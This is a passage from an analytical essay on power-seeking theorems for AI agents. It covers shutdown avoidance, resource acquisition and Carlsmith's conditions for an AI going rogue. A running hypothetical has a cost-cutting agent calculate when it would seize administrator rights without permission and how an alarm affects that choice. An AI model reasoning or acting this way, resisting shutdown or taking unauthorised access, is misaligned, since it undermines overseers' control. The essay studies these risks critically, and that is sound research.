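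The general theorem compares two actions by the futures they make possible. If the first action's futures include a copy of the second's, with the states relabelled, then the first action is optimal for most reward functions and tends to lead to more power. Both results require conditions, chiefly that the agent has no other way to reach the states in question.

This theorem doesn't cover the choice between a room and shutdown. Shutting down takes one step, while reaching a state in which the agent can stay takes two, so neither room contains an exact copy of shutdown. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. These agents tend to choose the option with more places to end up. If the rewards are again independent random numbers between 0 and 1, going right is best about 47 percent of the time, going left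 29 percent and shutting down 24 percent. Similarly, staying alive is best under most reward functions in the video game Pac-Man, even though most of these functions have nothing to do with the game's score.

The same theorem applies to any single state that an agent could stay in forever. For example, a robot that maximizes its long-run average reward also tends not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room. But the robot can pass through the centre and move on, whereas it can't return from shutdown, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown altogether.

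An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The second action is still twice as likely to be optimal, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

The theorems also assume perfect choice, because they describe optimal policies. To follow such a policy reliably, an agent would have to know its whole environment and its own rewards, and work out the best actions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide part of the world from the agent. They expect the main conclusions to hold under these conditions too, but have not proved it. They also conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, which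 is much closer to the danger people worry about than anything the theorems prove.

### Power as a choice of lotteries

Tarsney wanted a result that does not depend on adding up rewards over time. His model uses decision trees, in which the agent's choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a list of final outcomes with their probabilities. One position gives the agent more power than another if it offers a larger set of lotteries.

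To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random. The draw must not favour any outcome over another or rule out any kind of preference, except that the agent must not be indifferent between all outcomes. A ranking of positions can then be convergent in three senses, depending on how this random agent chooses between a higher-ranked position and a lower-ranked one:

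- **Weakly convergent:** the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- **Strictly convergent:** the agent is more likely to choose it.
- **Absolutely convergent:** the agent chooses it with probability 1.

Tarsney's first proposition is that it is strictly but not absolutely convergent to prefer a position that offers every lottery another position offers, plus some extra ones. Suppose position A lets the agent pick any of three outcomes, while position B lets it pick only the first or second. One time in three, the agent's favourite is the third outcome, so it chooses A. Otherwise the two positions are equally good and it picks one at random. Overall, it chooses A two times in three.

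The second proposition gives absolute convergence, but it requires the better position to expand the set of lotteries in every direction. Suppose B gives each of the three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while A lets the agent raise any one of them to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/4 each. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes prefers A and will accept some risk to get it. For an agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, B is worth 0.5 and A is worth 0.625. This agent would try for A as long as the risk of getting the worst outcome instead was below 20 percent.

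The third proposition allows outcomes to be relabelled, as Turner and colleagues do, but then only weak convergence holds. Suppose B is a single lottery that gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, A contains B's lottery and one more. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will still choose B, and an agent with the opposite preference will choose A. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so it is no more likely to choose A than B. Strict convergence holds again under a fourth, more demanding definition of power.

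These results support some of the familiar instrumental goals. An agent that survives can usually still choose to do nothing, so it has at least the options it would have if it were destroyed. Free information can't remove options either, since the agent can ignore it. The cost-cutting agent could likewise hold administrator rights without using them, but if merely holding them makes the security team suspicious, the agent may lose some options as it gains others, and then neither of the first two propositions applies.

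Most real choices involve trade-offs like this, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank the options in all of them in a way that random agents will tend to follow. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4 and leaves the others at 1/12 each.

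| Agent | Value of ruling out one outcome | Value of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent wants to bring about the one good outcome. To predict which option an unknown agent will choose, we need to know what sort of goals it is likely to have, but the argument was supposed to work without that knowledge. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may be of limited use for predicting behaviour, except for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power.

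Tarsney assumes perfect choice in these proofs in valuing each position by the best lottery available from it. The agent must know the tree and its probabilities, and be certain that its utilities won't change and that it will keep choosing perfectly.

An older model, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), deals with resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, each of which adds to the agent's utility depending on its final state. The agent spends resources to act in each region, and some actions produce more resources than they use. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and the region's resources would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. A further theorem covers agents that do care about the region. Suppose using resources from the region where humans live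 would raise the utility an agent can achieve elsewhere from 100 to 115. If the state of the human region can change the agent's utility by at most 10, every optimal strategy still takes resources from it. The agent will trade with people only while trade yields more utility than force. The model assumes that the agent picks the best of all feasible strategies, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit is close to assuming that it is omniscient.

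### From useful power to catastrophic power

Most of the philosophical objections to these theorems don't depend on the agent making mistakes, so they can't be answered by supposing that the agent is more capable. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- **Goal realization:** certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
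- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

An agent could find power very useful and still not want it at humanity's expense. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Turner and colleagues' theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They might explain why an agent that was trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, but not why it would try to disempower humanity.

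Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version of the argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The theorems give a simple account for ideal agents, in which an option promotes a goal if it raises the best expected result the agent can get.

The natural reply to Thorstad is that an ideal maximiser holds back only for the sake of something it values. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent that could gain 15 units by exploiting the human region did so despite a mild concern for the region, worth up to 10 units. If that concern were worth up to 20 units, the theorem would no longer apply. So the disagreement is about how much the agent would care about people compared with what it could gain from taking over. An agent's ability to choose perfectly doesn't settle this, so Thorstad's objection holds even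 for a perfectly capable agent.

An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), raises the related "wise fool" problem. It objects that these arguments treat AI agents as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to respond to the reasons against doing so. This objection is less convincing for ideal agents, because an agent could understand that people object to losing control and still not care. Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and fairly points out that the claim that highly capable agents will lack the motivation needs an argument, which the theorems don't provide.

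### Dreamland

Thorstad also objects to the counting of states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state in the two-room example with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. If Dreamland has ten states and we draw the rewards independently as before, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward goes there in about 76 percent of draws, compared with 24 percent for the single shutdown state.

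Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive answers. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case we could make AI agents safe by giving them a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same. But then the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to how attractive it is, and we can no longer infer from shutdown being only one state that agents will avoid it.

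The second answer seems right to me about how agents would behave, but we can accept it without giving up the whole argument. An agent that cares about something in the outside world will probably see little difference between different ways of counting sheep, while states of the outside world differ in many ways that might matter to it.

 

That reply assumes something about which differences agents tend to care about, and counting states can't justify that assumption. Greater capability wouldn't justify it either, because a perfect agent might well go to Dreamland if its rewards distinguished between hundreds of ways of counting sheep.

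### Whether permuted rewards tell us about actual agents

Thorstad's most basic objection is that shuffled rewards have no influence on what an agent does. Suppose an agent in the two-room example assigns a reward of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each inner state on the left and 1 to each inner state on the right. It will shut itself down. If we swapped the 3 with one of the 1s, it would go right instead, but the agent maximises only the rewards it has.

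The permutations would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with any of them. Thorstad doubts that it could, and compares the agent to a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob, blackmail or murder her. The person gives helping a value of 1 and the three crimes large negative values. Of the 24 ways to shuffle these four values, 18 make a crime the best option. This doesn't mean that the person came close to becoming a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list would not make them more dangerous.

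Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that designers try to specify good reward functions, but that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney likewise treats convergence as only one premise. If agents tend to seek power by default, we also need to know how reliably training removes that tendency, and Tarsney takes no firm view on that.

Thorstad is right that the theorems don't give a probability that any actual AI will seek power. If the orthogonality thesis is true, they don't give one for a perfectly capable agent either, and Thorstad would need a separate argument for the suggestion that a superintelligent agent would learn enough morality to prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity.

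### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow accepts much of what Thorstad disputes. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent and ideally rational agent called Sia, whose desires we draw at random, and asks which choices Sia would tend to make. In a one-off decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Neither act leads to further choices, so neither gives Sia more options.

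When choosing among three or more acts, Sia is slightly biased towards those that leave less to chance. If an act has many possible results, their values tend to average out, so the act is less likely to be very good or very bad for Sia than an act with one certain result. Sia picks the best act, so she chooses the more predictable acts more often. In Gallow's three-act example, Sia chooses the most predictable act 38 percent of the time and the least predictable 29 percent of the time. It is far from clear that this bias favours gaining power, which can make the future less predictable.

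Sia shows two more biases when one choice leads to another. First, it tends to keep its options open. If Sia can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine others, today's prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it usually waits. Second, Sia tends to preserve its desires in many simple cases, which fits Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires this.

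But a tendency to keep options open can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If Sia survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Gallow calculates that, other things being equal, Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices later.

This conflicts with Tarsney's support for survival less than it seems to. Gallow lets Sia care about how a result comes about as well as the result itself, so being safe now and being safe after three rounds of roulette count as different outcomes. Neither option then offers everything the other does, so Tarsney's first two propositions don't apply. More resources or permissions can add to what an agent could already achieve if it cares only about results, but if it also cares about how it gets the resources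 or permissions, power gained by breaking a rule may be worth less to it than no extra power. A perfectly capable agent can have either kind of preference, so Gallow's objection applies to it too.

Gallow also warns against making power useful by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then it is useful only in the sense that any free item is, such as a birthday candle. Tarsney replies that his results are not trivial, because they show that agents will sometimes take risks or make sacrifices to gain power.

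Gallow points out that a bias can make power-seeking more likely without making it likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Tarsney answers that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. It would be, but the theorems don't show that the chance is anywhere near 50 percent for an agent that would lose a lot by failing. Tarsney thinks the most interesting thing left to calculate is how likely an agent is to seek power when it has only a limited chance of success.

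## Whether power stays useful to an agent with limited abilities

An agent can fall short of the ideal by failing to pick its best option or by failing to carry out the option it picks. The theorems about ideal agents still apply surprisingly well to an agent that chooses poorly, but much less well to one that executes poorly. Such an agent may do better not to seek power when failed attempts have bad consequences.

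### Agents that choose badly

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the original theorems to agents that do not choose optimally. Its simplest example is a Pac-Man game with three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, Pac-Man eats a cherry, or Pac-Man eats an apple. The agent can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in six ways. An agent that picks its favourite ending heads for the ghost in the two cases where the ghost is worth 10, and stays alive and eats fruit in the other four.

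If the agent prefers the ghost, we can redirect it to the cherry by swapping those two values, or to the apple in the same way. A decision procedure is *retargetable* if rearranging its settings can redirect it like this. The settings might be utilities, rewards or any other numbers that determine what it chooses. More exactly, let $p(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that a procedure with settings θ brings about an outcome in the set *A*. The procedure is *n*-retargetable from *A* to *B* if there are *n* rearrangements that each turn every setting favouring *A* into one favouring *B*, without ever producing the same setting twice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, among all the rearrangements θ′ of any θ,

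$$\#\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta')>p(A\mid\theta')\}\ \ge\ n\cdot\#\{\theta' : p(A\mid\theta')>p(B\mid\theta')\}$$

In the Pac-Man game, *A* is the ghost, *B* is the two fruits and *n* is 2. The proof only counts settings. Each setting that favours the ghost has two partners that favour fruit, and no two settings share a partner, so the result doesn't depend on the agent choosing well. Even an agent that always picks the ending it values least will survive under four of the six possible orders of the three endings.

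| How the agent picks an ending | Orders that favour survival | Orders that favour the ghost | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Takes the worst | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks at random, with much better odds for higher values | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Draws two at random and takes the better | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks at random from those worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Ignores the values and picks at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |

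The result also covers agents that pick at random from some top fraction of their options, and more generally any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of its options, as long as the larger set of options contains copies of the smaller one. It doesn't cover a procedure that goes to the ghost whatever its settings are.

This breadth makes the theorem less alarming than its title. Averaged over the six orders, every procedure in the table leads to survival exactly two thirds of the time, because two of the three endings involve survival. The agent that picks at random therefore "seeks power" as much as the one that takes the best ending, though nobody would expect it to try hard to survive. The theorem describes where agents tend to end up, and we can infer little from it about how hard they would try to get there.

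The agents in the table may have poor judgment, but they all reliably bring about the ending they choose. Even the random agent does this after picking an ending at random. Turner and Tadepalli note that driving to a randomly chosen destination is different from turning the steering wheel at random.

### Algorithms that never leave the first room

In their analysis of learning algorithms, Turner and Tadepalli no longer assume that the agent acts optimally. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects items such as keys and swords. Suppose an agent's reward depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that could reach any of them would leave the room under most reward functions.

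DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room. It never encounters the rewards elsewhere, so they can't influence what it learns, and no rearrangement of the rewards will make it leave. Suppose the first room contains a key, and another algorithm can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. If the key is worth more than the sword, the trained agent can stay in the first room. If we swap the two rewards, it leaves to get the sword. This second algorithm is retargetable because it can find enough of the game's rewards for changes in them to affect what it does.

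Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since much of what makes an algorithm good is that we can use it for many tasks. In 2022 they thought trained agents were not yet in danger of resisting their designers, because the agents couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions this would take.

For an uneven agent, retargetability probably varies with the kind of outcome. An agent that explores computer systems well but learns almost nothing about people might be easy to redirect towards outcomes that require a password but nearly impossible to redirect towards outcomes that require allies. Better training could make such an agent more retargetable in one area while leaving it just as hard to redirect in another.

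### Goals that fit the training

Thorstad's objection to counting permuted goals applies here too, since an agent acts on the goals it has and developers do not choose its rewards at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) answers part of this objection by counting only the reward functions for which the trained agent's behaviour in the training situations was optimal. The paper calls these the training-compatible goal set.

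One example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent receives a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" lead to the same behaviour, and both belong to the set of goals consistent with the training rewards. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on and reach states that it can revisit many times. Suppose its goal makes shutting down the best choice. The shutdown state must then have a higher reward than a revisitable state, because the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once. If we swap the two rewards, the agent can collect the higher one repeatedly, so carrying on becomes the better choice. The new goal still fits the training, because the agent never visited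 either state during training.

With *n* revisitable states, there are *n* such swaps, so at least *n* goals favour carrying on for every goal that favours shutdown. The share of goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is therefore at least

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is half for one revisitable state and 90 percent for nine. Only states that the agent can reach soon enough count towards *n*, since the discounted number of visits must be greater than 1. With a discount rate of 0.9, a state in which the agent can stay forever counts if the agent can get there within 22 steps. With a discount rate of 0.99, the limit is 459 steps. A more patient agent thus has more reasons to stay on.

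Krakovna and Kramar list the simplifying assumptions they need:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

The random choice of goal is the hardest assumption to accept. It means the rewards in new states are interchangeable, as though training had taught the agent nothing about what to value outside the situations it saw. Thorstad agrees that simple agents can generalise badly, and mentions one that learned to open chests with keys and then began collecting keys for their own sake. But he thinks a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes.

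The way shutdown is modeled also favors the result. Because the shutdown state gives its reward only once, an agent with a discount rate of 0.9 would choose to stay on even if that reward were nine times the reward it could get at every step in another state. If rewards could be negative, an agent that lost a point for every step it kept running would have a good reason to shut down.

The biggest problem for uneven agents is the proof's unlisted assumption that the agent acts optimally for its goal in the new situation. The proof therefore assumes that the agent's abilities have generalised perfectly to a situation unlike any it has seen, even though its goal may have generalised badly. An uneven agent might well have the unintended goal and still pursue it badly.

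### Power relative to ability

Defining power as the best result that any policy could achieve greatly overstates almost everyone's power. Alex Turner, who led the work on the original theorems, gave an example in a 2020 talk, *Power as Easily Exploitable Opportunities*. Suppose a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. Some bizarre sequence of twitches would probably incapacitate them all, because human brains are not secure systems. An optimal policy would begin with those twitches, so by this definition you are still quite powerful. Turner instead proposes measuring how well you could achieve a range of goals from this position, using the plans you are able to find.

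Turner and colleagues make this precise in an appendix to their paper on optimal policies. They replace the optimal policy in the definition of power with the best policy the agent knows for each goal. They then describe an agent whose number of actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. At the start, half of the actions take it left and half take it right. On the left, half lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth.

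An agent that learns by trying actions at random will soon find both final states on the left, but it will practically never find the two rare ones on the right. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, as before, the two sides compare as follows:

| Position | Power of a perfect agent | Power of the agent that learned by trial |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Right | 3/4 | 1/2 |

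The perfect agent gains power by going right, while the limited agent gains it by going left. The limited agent's constraints change which position is powerful, as well as how much power it has. We therefore can't predict what an uneven agent will find useful by assuming it will behave like a weaker version of a perfect agent.

It is hard to say which plans an agent can find. When Ben Pace raised this problem at the talk, Turner suggested limiting the agent's experience or stopping its search after a certain time, but had no clean answer. Rob Miles, another listener, asked whether an agent in a box that can think of a way out already has the power it would have outside. Turner replied that an agent that thought escape was too hard would see itself as gaining power only after someone let it out. An uneven agent could thus gain power suddenly and without seeking it, for example when an engineer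 gives it a tool that happens to suit its strengths.

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, also make power depend on ability, but they hold the agent's goal fixed. They distinguish three things that people mean by power:

- **Resource control power** is control over things that matter to humanity, including money, materials and other people's decisions.
- **Goal robust power** is being in a position to achieve one's actual goal even if circumstances change.
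- **Goal agnostic power** is being in a position to achieve many different goals, so that an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal would still expect it to succeed.

One argument is that a capable agent with a distant goal will predictably seek goal-robust power. If two people are taking a bus to the airport and only one can afford a taxi, that person has more power because they can still catch the flight if the bus breaks down. In chess, controlling the centre of the board helps a player whatever the opponent does next. But what makes a plan robust depends on the planner's abilities, since a car makes it easier to get to work on time every day only if you can drive.

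An agent's best route to a goal depends on its abilities and quirks, which makes it much harder to predict that the agent will seek control over resources. Levinstein and Rushing imagine someone who wants 100,000 followers on Twitter. That person could become famous for something else, get rich and pay people to follow, become very good at writing scathing posts, or take over the world and force everyone to follow. Likewise, an AI with no physical presence of its own might prefer to keep humans around to trade with. Levinstein and Rushing conclude that we should be agnostic about whether advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity, and put the probability that it would at 25 percent.

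Levinstein and Rushing's claim that agents will seek goal-robust power is plausible partly because it is so modest. Almost any agent that plans ahead will try to set itself up for success, but, as they say, we can't predict from this what it will do without knowing its goal and its abilities. They also think an agent needs four abilities to seek this kind of power: it must distinguish how the world is from how it wants the world to be, judge how likely a plan is to fail, work backwards from its goal to what must first be true, and keep breaking those conditions down into smaller ones. An uneven agent might have all four in software engineering but be unable to judge how likely a plan is to fail when the plan involves people.

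Weakness can also make some kinds of power more useful. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and extra resources would give it a second, independent attempt. Its chance of success then rises from *p* to $1-(1-p)^2$, a gain of $p(1-p)$. An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time gains less than 5 percentage points, one that succeeds half the time gains 25, and one that succeeds 1 percent of the time gains about 1. Resources that allow another attempt, such as spare time and backups, are therefore most useful to an agent of middling ability and help little if the agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

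### An illustration with nine outcomes

A made-up example shows how much these limits might matter. An agent can stop, which leads to one outcome, or continue, which can lead to any of nine others. Continuing stands for keeping or gaining power. Each of the ten outcomes has a utility drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent knows all ten utilities.

A perfect agent continues unless stopping is its favourite outcome, so it continues with probability 0.9. An agent that can reach only three of the nine outcomes available by continuing compares stopping with the best of those three, so its probability of continuing falls to 0.75.

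Now suppose the agent can aim for any of the nine, but its attempt succeeds only with probability *p*. If it fails, it lands on one of the nine at random. The agent continues when the expected utility of doing so is higher than the utility of stopping. Since the utility of stopping is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that it lies below some number is just that number. The probability of continuing is therefore the average value of continuing. The best of nine outcomes is worth 0.9 on average and a random one is worth 0.5, which gives

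$$P(\text{continue}) = 0.9p + 0.5(1-p)$$

If failure has a utility of 0 instead, perhaps because someone shuts the agent down and undoes its work, the second term disappears:

$$P(\text{continue}) = 0.9p$$

| Chance of success, *p* | Continues if failure leads to a random outcome | Continues if failure is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 23% |
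| 0 | 50% | 0% |

When failure is harmless, limited ability weakens the tendency to continue but never reverses it. The agent usually stops, however, if failure is harmful and *p* is below 5/9 (about 56 percent). So an agent can have good reason to stop even when continuing would open nine times as many outcomes to it.

This doesn't contradict Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which requires the larger set of options to contain copies of the smaller one. Continuing offers this agent only gambles, none of which is a copy of the guaranteed outcome it gets by stopping.

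The figures also depend on what kinds of goals are likely. Suppose an agent is easy to please, like the one in Tarsney's model, and values nine of the ten outcomes at 1 and the other at 0. In nine of the ten possible arrangements, stopping is worth 1 and the bad outcome is among the other nine. If failure leads to a random outcome, continuing then carries a small risk and no possible gain, so the agent stops even if it succeeds 99 percent of the time. A perfect agent would be indifferent in those nine cases. For goals like this, slight unreliability is enough to reverse the tendency.

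So far the agent has known its own chance of success. If it doesn't, its choice depends on the chance it believes it has, while the result depends on its true chance. Call the believed chance *q* and the true chance *p*, and let failure be worth 0. The agent continues with probability 0.9*q*, and its average utility is

$$\frac12+\frac{9}{11}\left(pq-\frac{q^2}{2}\right)$$

where 9/11 is the average square of the best of the nine utilities.

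| True chance | Believed chance | How often it continues | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 36% | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 81% | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 36% | 0.73 |

The overconfident agent in the second row averages less than the 0.5 an agent would get by always stopping, even though it is trying to maximise its utility. By the formula, this happens whenever an agent believes its chance of success is more than twice what it really is. Limited ability therefore makes power less useful, but it makes an agent less likely to seek power only if the agent knows its limits. An agent that underrates itself passes up power it could have used well.

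### What the cost-cutting agent can use

The cost-cutting agent is good with code but bad with people and long projects, so its chance of success differs for each kind of power it might gain.

More processors would be very useful to the agent. It could use them to test thousands of possible schedules, and a bad schedule does little harm because the agent can discard it and try another. If it used the processors well 95 percent of the time and its failures were harmless, it would continue 88 percent of the time in the illustration, almost as often as a perfect agent. Permission to read every department's billing records would be nearly as useful, for much the same reason.

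Administrator rights are less straightforward, even if the company grants them freely. Shutting down a machine takes only technical skill, but knowing whether anyone needs it can take knowledge of the company. For example, a server that nobody has touched for eleven months might produce the annual accounts. Suppose the agent judges such cases correctly 70 percent of the time. If a wrong shutdown is a disaster, the figure from the illustration is 63 percent. If the agent can restore the machine from a backup and end up no worse off than with a random outcome, the figure rises to 78 percent. The ability to undo mistakes is a kind of power, and this agent needs it more than an agent that judged people better would.

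A perfect agent would want authority to negotiate with suppliers and control of a two-year budget, but an agent with the same goal and limited abilities may not benefit from either. If it got a good deal only 30 percent of the time and otherwise locked the company into a bad contract, it would usually do better to leave the negotiating to someone else. It would benefit from controlling the budget only if it could keep to one plan for long enough.

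If the agent considered only the technical part of a plan to take administrator rights without permission, it might believe its chance of success was 90 percent when it was really 40 percent. Like the overconfident agent in the illustration, it would then go ahead in most cases and do worse on average than if it had never tried. The company could lower the true chance further with a hidden alarm, but this would not deter the agent, which would still believe its chance was 90 percent.

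## Whether an agent with a weak world model notices that power is useful

So far, the cost-cutting agent has known that administrator rights exist and has misjudged only its chance of getting them. An agent with a weaker world model might never think of the rights, which would make it less likely to seek them. Or it might think of them but overlook how the company would respond, which would make it more likely to seek them. We therefore can't tell whether a weak world model makes an agent more or less likely to seek power until we know whether it misses the benefits of power or the costs.

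### Carlsmith's prerequisites

In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith sets out what has to be true of an AI before it "goes rogue", meaning that it seeks or keeps power in harmful ways that nobody intended. The first four conditions in the table concern agency, the next two motivation, and the last incentives.

| Condition | What it requires | The cost-cutting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic planning | It can search for plans, compare them and carry one out | Yes, for machines and schedules |
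| Planning-driven behaviour | Its plans determine what it does in the case at hand | Usually, when it moves jobs between servers |
| Execution coherence | It carries out the plan it chose | Only if the plan is short |
| Consideration of rogue options | Its search includes a plan to take power | For passwords and permissions, but rarely for anything that depends on people |
| Consequentialism | It cares about some outcome in the world | Yes, a lower bill |
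| Adequate time horizon | It has time to gain the power and use it | Yes, up to a year |
| Incentives | Taking power looks better than its best alternative | Depends on reactions it cannot predict |

Carlsmith notes that when a language model writes a business plan on request, it doesn't choose its words by predicting their effects, so planning isn't driving its behaviour. If the cost-cutting agent could write a good memo on how an AI might seize the company's servers, that would show it has the knowledge, but not that it considers such plans while it works.

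An agent might fail to consider a plan that it would have rejected anyway, as most employees never think of embezzling. It might also fail to consider a plan that it would have liked, as in Carlsmith's example of a guiltless sociopath who never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbour. Carlsmith finds it more worrying to rely on the second kind of oversight, because safety then depends on the agent continuing to make mistakes. In an uneven agent, such mistakes may be common and last a long time, but they could also end abruptly, perhaps after the agent reads a single email that mentions who approves the budget.

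Carlsmith thought in early 2025 that existing agents already met four of the conditions, at least weakly: planning, planning-driven behaviour, execution coherence and consequentialism. He found it harder to say whether these agents consider rogue options or look far enough ahead.

To explain the incentive condition, Carlsmith describes an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live on the run. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job, wants the money, minds lying and stealing, and fears being caught. An agent with a poor world model can weigh any of these factors wrongly.

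Suppose the cost-cutting agent values administrator rights at 10 units and expects a 50% chance of getting them if it tries. It would lose 2 units by breaking the rules, whether or not it succeeded, and another 20 if it failed, because a manager would switch it off. Trying is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 − 2 = −7, so it doesn't try. If it doesn't foresee that the manager would switch it off, it leaves out the loss of 20 and values trying at 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, so it tries. If it never notices that the rights would be useful, it doesn't make the comparison.

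### When an agent must have a world model

These mistakes can come from a poor model of the agent's physical or digital setting, of other people, or of its own abilities. For example, an agent may know exactly which machines a password unlocks but not who would notice if it used the password, or whether it could manage the machines.

Any of these models can be implicit in the agent's policy instead of being a separate component. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes this, and adds that researchers use "world model" for many different things, including video generators and simulators. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent performs close enough to the best possible level on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals, it must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and its policy contains all the information needed to simulate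 that environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that involve chance or that the agent can only partly observe.

The condition that goals be varied is the important one for an uneven agent. The cost-cutting agent can achieve almost any goal on a group of servers, so it must have a good model of servers, including what an administrator's password does. It can't achieve such a wide range of goals involving people, so the theorem gives us no reason to think it has a good model of them. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses everything it has learned. Its policy could contain the information that a password would help without the agent ever considering a plan to take it.

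### Models of the digital and physical setting

An agent can be very good at a task and still have a poor model of the setting. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained neural networks on turn-by-turn directions between points on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They trained one network only on shortest routes and another on random routes. The first found the shortest route for 97 percent of journeys that were not in its training data.

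The researchers then introduced detours, replacing some of the network's turns with random turns that the streets allowed. This is how often each network still reached the destination by a valid route:

| Chance that a turn is replaced | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

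The network trained only on efficient driving learned little about the rest of the city. An agent that learns from examples of skilled, orderly work may likewise have a poor model of what happens when it does something unusual, such as taking power without permission.

Even the network trained on random routes had an incoherent map. When the researchers reconstructed the city from the routes it gave, they got streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The network also often failed to recognise that two different routes had led to the same place.

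Ordinary tests can miss such problems because they check one step at a time. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

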